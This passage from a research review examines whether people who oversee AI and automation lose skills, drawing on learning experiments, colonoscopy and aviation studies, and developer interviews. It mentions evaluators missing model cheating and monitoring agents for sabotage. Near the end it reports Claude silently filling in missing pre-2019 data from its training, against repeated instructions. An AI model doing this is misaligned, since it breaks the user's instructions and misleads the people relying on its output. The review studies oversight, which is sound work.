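People's scores with AI also overstated what they could do once it was taken away. Anyone who judges reviewers' competence from their work with a tool may therefore overestimate how well they would do without it.

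### Tutors and explanations designed to teach

The design of the AI can make a large difference. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics pupils. The researchers compared ordinary classroom practice with a chatbot that would supply answers and an AI tutor designed to make pupils work through the problem. Practice scores rose by 48% with the chatbot and 127% with the tutor. Pupils then took an exam without AI. Compared with pupils who had practised without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower, and those who had used the tutor did no worse.

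Bastani and colleagues assigned pupils to the two tools at random, so their result is better evidence for guided help than the patterns in Shen and Tamkin's recordings. It also came from a real school exam, not a quiz for paid volunteers. But an organisation uses an AI reviewing tool to get through work rather than to teach, as a tutor does, so it might not accept a tool that withholds the answer.

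In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to teach people without withholding anything. Gajos and Mamykina had earlier found that people didn't improve when an AI gave them recommendations with explanations, even if the explanations contained useful facts. Buçinca's team thought the usual explanation was part of the problem, because it justifies the AI's choice without addressing what the person was thinking.

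In each task, participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person, such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons for pilates. A contrastive explanation starts with a prediction that many people would choose resistance training, then explains why pilates is better for flexibility. The 628 participants did five tasks alone, 14 under one of five conditions, and five more alone.

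On the last five tasks, people who had seen contrastive explanations chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 39% for people who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for people who had worked without AI. The advantage was modest over ordinary explanations (d = 0.35) and larger over no AI (d = 0.65). Ordinary explanations did no detectable harm. Another group saw a contrastive explanation only after making their own choice. They later scored 43%, which was not clearly different from either of the other AI groups, and they felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the explanation before choosing.

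This seems to contradict the experiments with fractions and puzzles, but the people without AI learned very different amounts from practice. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people who used no AI nearly doubled their rate through practice. In the exercise task, people without AI were right 31% of the time during the 14 tasks and 32% afterwards, so practice taught them almost nothing. AI may do harm when it replaces practice that people would have learned from, and help when it provides information they wouldn't get from practice. Reviewers who never find out whether their verdicts were right are more like the people in the exercise task. An AI's explanation of where reviewers usually go wrong might teach them more than reviewing another thousand transcripts would.

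### Experiments that found no later harm

Karny and colleagues (2024) gave people AI help with decisions in a changing situation. According to Trattner, the help improved performance at the time, but the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit after it ended. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes a similar result from a randomised experiment with 117 university students. ChatGPT improved the essays of the students who used it, but their gains in knowledge did not differ significantly from those of students in the other conditions. Such results count against the idea that any use of AI weakens people. They don't prove that the effect was zero, because an effect as small as the d of 0.20 for fractions is easy to miss without several hundred participants.

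In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina and asked them to answer an email from their boss by diagnosing a business problem from several documents. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone had to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details of the case without AI.

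People who had used AI did no worse on these questions than people who hadn't. Those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. Within the AI group, people who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies whether or not they put in much effort, but did well on the later questions only if they had worked hard at the task.

The questions were about the same case, so they tested whether people had understood it, not whether they could diagnose another. Cruces and colleagues don't treat the follow-up as a general test of skill formation. But an overseer often needs to understand the specific case, because someone who approves an AI's account of a failure should be able to explain that failure without the AI.

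Paying people for correct answers may also have affected the results. Cruces and colleagues paid people according to how well they did, including on the questions without AI, and Wu and colleagues paid a bonus for each puzzle solved in the last phase. People were not clearly less accurate after using AI in either experiment. Liu and colleagues paid people the same amount whatever they answered, and the AI users in their experiment solved fewer problems. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only a possibility, but repeating the fractions experiment with a bonus for correct answers would be a cheap way to test it.

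### Trials with experienced workers

Professionals have taken part in a few of these experiments, but nearly always as beginners at the task. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave management consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to ChatGPT and training in using it for data-science tasks outside their expertise. These consultants did better than a control group on all three tasks, but when they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they showed no evidence of knowing more than the control group. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes the wearer stronger only while it is on. Their working paper reports 573 participants, while Neely's *The skill was in the tool, not the person* (2026) gives 487 for the version in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

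The consultants had not lost any skills. With AI, they had temporarily done a data scientist's work without becoming data scientists. A company that gave raters an AI tool for judging legal answers could similarly mistake their good results for a sign that they were learning law.

Many of Shen and Tamkin's programmers were experienced too. Roughly half had been coding for at least seven years, and at every level of experience the people with AI scored lower on average than those without. This suggests that general experience doesn't protect someone who is learning a new tool. The quiz covered only the new library, so it didn't measure what happens to the skills they already had.

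The shortage extends to medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured how clinicians performed without AI after being exposed to it. That was the colonoscopy study, which was not randomized.

### Learning less and losing a skill

Most of these experiments measure what Trattner calls a transfer effect:

transfer effect = average later score after practice with AI − average later score after the comparison activity

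Researchers can easily mistake a negative transfer effect for a loss of skill. In the puzzle experiment, all three groups started at about the same level. The group with cheap help then improved by 1.32 objects a minute and the group without AI by 1.95, so the transfer effect was about −0.63. The people with cheap help improved less than they could have, which is a mild form of missed formation.

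The result can also depend on what the comparison group did. AI users may look worse than people who practised unaided but better than people who didn't practise at all. The first comparison is relevant to an organisation whose reviewers would otherwise read transcripts themselves. The second is more relevant if there are so many transcripts that nobody would have read them.

To show that someone has lost a skill, researchers need to test them before and after on comparable material. Liu and colleagues came closest to this in their second experiment. Among people who mainly asked the AI for answers, the share of problems solved was 11 percentage points lower at the end than at the beginning, while the comparison group hardly changed. But the problems at the end were different from those at the beginning. Less practice and less effort are also more likely explanations than lost skill, because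 adults are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes.

The timing of the tests also limits what they show. Shen and Tamkin, Liu, Wu, Cruces and Buçinca all tested people in the same session in which they used the AI. Trattner recommends waiting before the test, because an immediate test may not distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones. After a delay, the results could look worse if people forget what they learned with AI faster, or better if they only needed a rest. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates showed lasting harm after AI-assisted coursework, so the effect may not always fade quickly. But that trial studied students learning a subject, and years of reviewing AI output could affect an expert quite differently.

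### Whether people learned to judge the AI

An overseer must also know when to reject what an AI produces, and most of these experiments gave people no practice at that. Wu and colleagues' simulated assistant was always right, and Liu and colleagues supplied theirs with the correct answers, so it made sense for participants to trust both. None of the researchers tested whether people who became worse at fractions or slower at puzzles also became worse at spotting a faulty AI answer.

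Buçinca and colleagues made their AI give poor advice on four of the 14 tasks, choosing plausible exercises so that the mistakes weren't obvious. On those tasks, people with AI were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone. Contrastive explanations had taught people more about exercise, but people with AI followed the bad advice 58% of the time with both contrastive and ordinary explanations. Experiments in which people check claims or rate AI answers are closer to an overseer's job.

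Among participants who had AI, those who felt more competent had not learned more than the others. Those who felt closer to the AI, on a measure that included trust, followed its bad advice more often.

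## Field studies of professionals who work with automation

The experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours, and most of the people in them were new to the task. Studies of working doctors, pilots and accountants cover months or years of automation use by people who already had the skills it might erode. But hospitals and airlines seldom choose at random who gets a new system, and other things usually change at the same time, so it is harder to tell what caused a decline in skill.

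### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let the researchers see how doctors performed without AI once they were used to having it on other days.

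The researchers compared about three months before the AI arrived with about three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the true drop could be small. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

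Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular help from AI made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and also suspected overreliance. If they are right, the doctors may still have been able to find the adenomas they missed but looked less carefully. The study can't separate this from a loss of skill. It counted the adenomas that doctors found but not the harmless growths they removed by mistake, so doctors who had become worse at telling the two apart would look the same as doctors who needed stronger evidence before removing a growth.

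Lack of practice doesn't explain the drop well. The doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 they did in the first. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also questioned whether anyone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

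On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before the AI arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. Across all days after the AI arrived, the centres' rate was 24% (331 of 1,382). If judgment had simply moved from the doctors to the tool, the combined rate should not have fallen. Budzyń and colleagues point out that a drop in unaided detection could also distort trials of AI. A trial that compared only the later days would seem to show that AI raised detection from 22.4% without it to 25.3% with it, although both rates were below the original 28.4%.

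### Whether the doctors or the patients changed

The detection rate may also have fallen, both on days with AI and on days without it, because the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. They were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 compared with 62, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. But age can't explain the whole drop, because the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points, far more than a three-year change in the median suggests. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

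Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani suggested that the extra work could have tired the doctors or left them less time for each patient. The new patients may also have differed from the old ones in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, especially as the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of all patients.

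Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers did not report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. They had no data on it. If the doctors had begun to withdraw the camera faster, the likely cause would be hurry or inattention, which a manager might fix by asking them to slow down. A loss of skill would be more plausible if they took as long as before and still found less. Zhou also found it unclear whether every patient in the later group had been randomly assigned to a day without AI.

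Critics have also pointed to outcomes that did not fall significantly, which Margondai and colleagues find difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. One of these outcomes, the average number of adenomas per examination, is weaker evidence against a loss of skill than it seems. It fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, while the main measure fell by 21%. The average was a noisier measure, so its fall could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.071).

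The figures for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, support the critics' case more strongly. Doctors found 0.062 per examination before the AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards. The doctors may have missed more of the minor growths while still catching the dangerous ones. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the confidence interval allows for a rise or fall of about half in the detection rate.

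In a letter responding to the Polish study and published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors who can rely on an AI to spot growths practise spotting less and turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They called this "skill reallocation" and wrote that the study shows it already happening. But Budzyń and colleagues measured none of those other tasks, so the study can't show that. The doctors may have become better at them, but the study found only that they detected fewer adenomas.

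The letter's practical advice, which doesn't depend on that claim, is that hospitals should audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular work with the AI switched off.

In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori called their study "hypothesis-generating" and said better trials must now determine whether the effect is real. They also agreed with another critic that the effect might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, a kind of growth that takes more mental effort to detect and that the study had left out of its detection rate.

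### Later colonoscopy studies

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no such drop, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across.

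| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, their detection rate was about the same as before they used it, after adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed.

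Pedersen and colleagues think the timing of the tests may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any bad habits had time to wear off. If that is right, the Norwegian result is only partly reassuring for AI oversight, because reviewers need to be alert on the day their checking tool breaks down, not several months later.

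Other explanations are possible. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been reluctant to use it. If they never relied on it, removing it would have had little effect on their performance. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed any decline in finding small ones. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14.

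A longer study from Japan also found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients, half of them examined with AI. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved in the rooms without AI, and those who started lower stayed about the same. As in the Polish study, the doctors alternated between working with AI and without it, so the timing of the tests can't explain why the results differ. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide some harm caused by the AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the findings, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

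Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the Japanese data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI and only 16 in the equally large group examined with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team answered, in *Reply to Henry and East*, that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so AI would have made little difference to whether a doctor saw them. The team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching didn't account for. That seems the likelier explanation, but a single detection rate still isn't enough to judge performance. A reviewer with an AI tool might similarly flag more errors in total while missing more of the serious ones.

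Newcomers may benefit from learning with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures when working independently than doctors who trained without it. This is evidence against missed formation, in which people who learn with AI never develop the skill themselves, but the study looked back at the records of only six doctors.

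### What airline pilots retain

Aviation has a longer history of automation than medicine, and researchers there have tested more than one kind of skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

The 16 pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand. On the approach to the airport, for example, none of them strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in either of the hand-flown conditions. Yet only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, turned off.

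The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Normally a computer tracks the aircraft's position and follows the route. Without it, pilots have to work out where they are from radio beacons and decide what to do next. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this kind of navigation, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune in to a beacon and fly to it, but they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. They also had trouble recognising instrument failures when the researchers secretly disabled the warning system and made some instruments give false readings.

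That last test is the closest to AI oversight, because the pilots had to notice an error that the automation had failed to flag. Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about roughly every two minutes during the flights. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% with the least automation. Those whose minds wandered more when they used automation tended to do worse on the navigation and fault-finding tasks. The researchers concluded that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but inattention may not have caused the worse performance. Pilots who were already weak at navigation may have found it harder to follow what the computer was doing.

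The results fit a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues describe, in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills but became significantly worse at tasks such as remembering procedures and picturing the aircraft's position. Like the 1998 meta-analysis of unused skills, this suggests that reviewing skills may fade faster than physical skills. But neither flying study tested anything like reviewing, and Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't measure how much any pilot had declined.

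Pilots' hand-flying skills can deteriorate too. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, using only the basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience, experience on the same type of aircraft or time since flight school did.

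This may not contradict the findings of Casner's team, which counted only large deviations. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed on average, and a pilot could become less precise without making a serious mistake. Long-haul pilots also make fewer landings than short-haul pilots, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from automation. Either way, employers can't rely on twenty years of experience to show that someone can still do a task they rarely perform.

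*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) comes closer to showing that pilots lost a skill they once had. When 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, their performance fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate. Captains must meet that standard to qualify, so any who fell short had probably become worse. Few people who oversee AI have taken a comparable test.

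### Accountants and customer-support agents

The clearest account of forgetting at work is a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had relied on an automated system (not an AI one) for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*

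Lost practice is an obvious explanation here, unlike in the Polish clinics, because the system had done the work for years. The accountants presumably noticed no problem while it was running. But this case study covers one group, chosen because something interesting happened there, so it shows that professionals can forget routine work without showing how often they do. Other firms may have switched off similar systems without much trouble.

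*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found the opposite result in customer support. It studied more than 5,000 support agents at a company that gave them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during text chats with customers, and the agents decided whether to use them. On average, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour with the assistant. When the system failed and the suggestions stopped, agents who had used it were still more productive than they had been before it was introduced. These gains were larger among agents who had used the assistant for longer and those who had followed its advice more closely.

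The agents seem to have learned good answers from the suggestions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop learning whenever AI does the thinking. The company introduced the assistant to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it. This makes it less likely that experience alone explains the agents' improvement.

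Even so, the result may not carry over to expert reviewers. The newer and less skilled agents, who gained the most, also had the most to learn, and the quality of the best agents' work fell slightly. The outages were unplanned breaks in otherwise regular use, so they can't show what would happen if the company withdrew the assistant for a year. Writing a helpful reply is also a different skill from noticing that a reply is wrong.

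The two cases differ most in how much of the work people could see. The accountants' system did the tasks for them, while the support agents read every suggestion, chose whether to send it and soon saw how the customer reacted. This fits Bainbridge's point that people learn a skill by using it. An AI tool that cleared most transcripts without a reviewer reading them would leave reviewers in the accountants' position. A tool that only suggested verdicts would be closer to the support agents' assistant, provided reviewers later learned which verdicts were right.

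### Rules that require practice

Some regulators require recent practice without waiting for proof that skills fade. In the United States, airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, or requalify before carrying passengers again. Other American rules vary with the kind of skill. Casner and colleagues explain that private pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but can't fly on instruments after six months of inactivity, because instrument flying is more mentally demanding.

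Operators of American nuclear reactors must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in the control room each quarter to keep their licences active. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they can resume. Operators must also pass an operating test every year. The test matters because an operator could spend every shift watching a reactor run normally and never practise for an emergency.

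Rules like these can easily count the wrong thing. The rule for airline pilots counts take-offs and landings but doesn't require practice at navigating without the computer, the skill that had faded most in Casner's study. The Federal Aviation Administration was encouraging airline pilots to practise flying by hand, but a 2016 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation*, found that the agency could not determine how often they did.

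Monitoring can also discourage practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand on ordinary flights because they fear triggering alerts in flight-data monitoring systems. A company that ranked its reviewers by speed could create the same problem, since anyone who read a transcript without the AI would fall behind.

A rule shows that regulators believe practice matters, but it isn't evidence that they are right. Everyone in the profession has to follow it, so there is no comparison group. One study came close to testing the American rule for airline pilots. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) compared eight pilots who met the rule with eight who had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. All 24 flew seven scenarios in a simulator.

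The pilots who had been away longest seemed slightly slower to gather and combine information. Knowledge of how the automated systems worked and interacted was more likely to fade than other knowledge. The researchers concluded that time away was not the only cause of the decline, and with eight people in each group they could not have measured precisely how much it contributed. The finding about automated systems is especially relevant to overseers, who need to understand the AI they are checking as well as its output. A rule requiring regular practice only without AI would do little to maintain that knowledge.

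### How far these jobs resemble AI oversight

These findings are more likely to apply to people who oversee AI if the professionals studied had similar chances to learn and similar errors to find.

| Job | When people learn they were wrong | How often there is something to find | How fast the task changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | Soon for a harmless growth they removed; perhaps years later for one they missed | In at least a quarter of patients | Slowly |
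| Flying | Usually within seconds or minutes | Serious failures are very rare | Slowly, except when pilots change aircraft |
| Accounting | Often when the books don't balance or an auditor checks them | Routine tasks come up all the time | Slowly |
| Customer support | Often within the same chat | In nearly every chat | With each new product |
| AI oversight | Often never, unless somebody checks again | From very common to very rare, depending on the role | With each new model |

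Colonoscopy is probably the closest match to AI oversight in the feedback people get. A laboratory examines what the doctor removes, so the doctor learns about false alarms, but a missed adenoma stays hidden unless another examination or a cancer reveals it. Similarly, if an evaluator accuses a model of cheating, a colleague may look at the transcript and disagree, but if the evaluator clears a transcript that does show cheating, probably nobody will open it again. Doctors and evaluators could both gradually learn from this to raise fewer alarms, even if they get no worse at telling good cases from bad ones.

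Overseers differ in how often they encounter errors. A red-teamer who attacks a weak model may succeed several times an hour and get as much practice as a support agent. Someone who watches a reliable AI agent for signs of sabotage rarely sees any, like an airline pilot waiting for an instrument to fail. The colonoscopy results are a poor guide to monitoring for sabotage, because doctors who find something in one patient out of four are often reminded what to look for.

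AI oversight changes faster than the work in any of these professions. The bowel looks the same as it did ten years ago, so a doctor whose detection rate has slipped can recover by practising the way they used to. An evaluator may spend years learning how one generation of models cheats, only to find that the next cheats in quite different ways. Losing the old skill might then do little harm, but an evaluator who has read only summaries in the meantime will also have missed the chance to see how the new models fail.

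## What AI developers and other professionals report about their own skills

Researchers have asked software engineers and doctors who work with AI every day how it has affected their work. Their answers cover things a detection rate doesn't measure, such as which tasks they have handed over to AI and why. The answers are much weaker evidence on whether anyone has become worse at finding errors.

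### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on its AI model, Claude. Anthropic (2025) published the results that December as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, so most still supervised Claude or checked its output.

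This supervision appeared to get lighter between February and August 2025. In the average transcript, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of times a person stepped in fell from 6.2 to 4.1, although the tasks had become harder.

Some engineers feared that their skills were fading. One said that debugging by hand used to involve reading a lot of irrelevant code, which taught people how the whole system worked, whereas Claude now takes them straight to the problem. The study describes a "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it too much. One person worried much more about losing the ability to supervise Claude than about losing the ability to code alone. A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed something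 "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

Other engineers were less worried, for different reasons. One said that working with Claude still involved careful thought and had sped up their learning. Another admitted to losing skill but expected it to come back if they ever needed it. A third doubted that coding would ever return to the way it was before AI.

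Only the first of these engineers denied losing skill. The second may be right about relearning, but a reviewer who has to catch a bug today doesn't have time to relearn the skill first. The third engineer's point doesn't resolve the paradox, because people who never write code by hand again may still have to judge AI-written code.

Many engineers said they had moved to higher-level work and now managed AI agents. One estimated that their job had shifted more than 70% towards reviewing and revising code. In *Fragments*, the software developer Fowler (2026) reports that senior developers at an industry retreat also expected to concentrate on the architecture of programs. Some attendees who had barely programmed for a decade had started again with AI.

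This could be a shift in where engineers apply their judgment, from individual lines of code to design. But they may come to delegate design too. Anthropic's staff said they usually kept design decisions for themselves, yet design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use in six months.

Staff also asked Claude many questions they would once have asked a colleague. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. But senior engineers who hear fewer of these questions have fewer chances to notice what junior staff have misunderstood.

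Anthropic was studying its own product, and its employees did not answer anonymously, so they may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. The engineers who reported losing skills had less obvious reason to exaggerate. The researchers interviewed the first 53 people who responded, which probably favoured those with strong opinions. The interviews therefore show that both views exist at the company, but not how common each is.

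The 2025 study is also old for this field. In a June 2026 podcast, transcribed by The Transcript Desk as *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said he returned from leave in February 2026 to a company that "felt and worked differently". He said some colleagues no longer programmed at all, and engineers were producing about eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2024. Some engineers in the 2025 study occasionally solved a problem without Claude to stay sharp, and it would be useful to know how many still do.

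Clark also mentioned a colleague's talk titled "I Have Locked the Doors and We Are Reading Transcripts", in which the colleague argued that staff needed to read more of the raw record of what AI systems do.

### Developers who supervise coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they check an agent's work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the 17 had at least seven years' programming experience.

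These developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They restricted what it could do, worked out a plan with it and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One wrote detailed requirements and a technical specification first, because checking every step the agent took was too slow. These documents now included decisions that a programmer used to make while coding. Few developers watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

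Reviewing the finished code was harder, and the developers relied on four shortcuts. The table's right-hand column gives an example of how each one could miss an error.

| Shortcut | How an error could get through |
|---|---|
| Judging the work by the agent's plan | The agent departs from the plan |
| Taking passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Nobody wrote a test for that fault |
| Skimming summaries and the names of functions | The fault is in a line that nobody reads |
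| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory | The developer reads the faulty line but doesn't recognise the fault |

The last shortcut can look like careful review, and a manager who counted lines reviewed couldn't tell them apart. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another developer also read every line, but did so because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked.

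Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more material than anyone can read. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same interviews as evidence that people's ability to oversee AI diminishes. (Passi is an author of both papers.) The interviews don't establish such a decline, because the researchers spoke to each developer only once and didn't test anyone's skills. A developer who relies on test results may still be able to read code as well as ever.

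Developers also said they felt distant from code they hadn't written. One who wanted to make a very small change, such as altering a font size, spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the AI's code worked. This developer didn't know that program, which is different from having forgotten how to program. Bainbridge's plant operators had a similar problem when they took over without knowing what the plant was doing.

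The concern seems common among experienced users. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on overseeing coding agents, includes a survey of 21 users, nearly all with at least eight years' programming experience. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of their own codebase, and 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review. A developer can regain an understanding of a codebase by reading it, but more reading may not be enough if they have lost the ability to recognise subtle bugs.

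### How newcomers would learn to check AI

All these developers learned to program before agents could do it for them. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) examines what happens to people who come later. In March 2026, Yu and Moon interviewed six senior software engineers in South Korea and eight people who were still studying or had recently graduated.

The seniors generally said AI let them do work they would once have given to juniors. One, a start-up founder, let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and noticed "no impact whatsoever". But a senior at a large company said juniors there still did and learned much the same things, with AI as an addition. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training at large companies may protect juniors' work, but their evidence is this one case.

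A student who had seen only good examples said, "I don't know what not to do." One of the seniors independently said that what makes someone senior is knowing how work should not be done. Reviewers of AI output need much the same knowledge. If AI corrects beginners' mistakes before they see the consequences, beginners may never learn to recognise those mistakes in the AI's work.

Another student got the same grade in two similar university courses, but felt they had learned much more in the one where they relied less on ChatGPT. In the other, they felt they had mostly become better at using ChatGPT. The student had first tried to do assignments alone, but gave up because classmates who used AI were getting nearly perfect marks. Telling students to practise without AI may therefore achieve little if doing so lowers their grades.

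Yu and Moon recruited participants through personal and professional contacts and didn't test their skills. The younger group mostly described their time at university, because they hadn't yet started their careers. AI may not be the only reason for the shortage of junior jobs, since the paper cites evidence that entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI had begun to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

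In a June 2026 interview, Reason's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), Clark said Anthropic was hiring more experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The Decoder reported this under the headline *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, which overstates the change. In the podcast, recorded a week earlier, Clark described a "barbell" pattern, in which Anthropic hired more senior people but still hired young people fluent with AI. Some teams were taking on slightly fewer young people than before.

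Clark's account suggests both relocation and missed formation. Judgment is moving to experienced people, who can use AI to test far more of their ideas than they could alone. If fewer beginners then get jobs where they can develop that judgment, the company will have fewer experienced people to promote later. It can hire from elsewhere, but that won't work for long if most companies also hire fewer beginners.

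This is an inference from what one executive said about hiring. Beginners might also learn to check AI by working with it, and employers have started to test for that ability. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said in the same podcast that the company used to ask economists to analyse data during an assessment but now increasingly looks at whether they can direct an AI and evaluate its work.

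McCrory gave an example of the kind of error they need to catch. When Claude couldn't get some data from before 2019, it didn't mention the problem and filled in figures from its training, even though McCrory had repeatedly told it not to. McCrory thought someone without the right background might have missed this.

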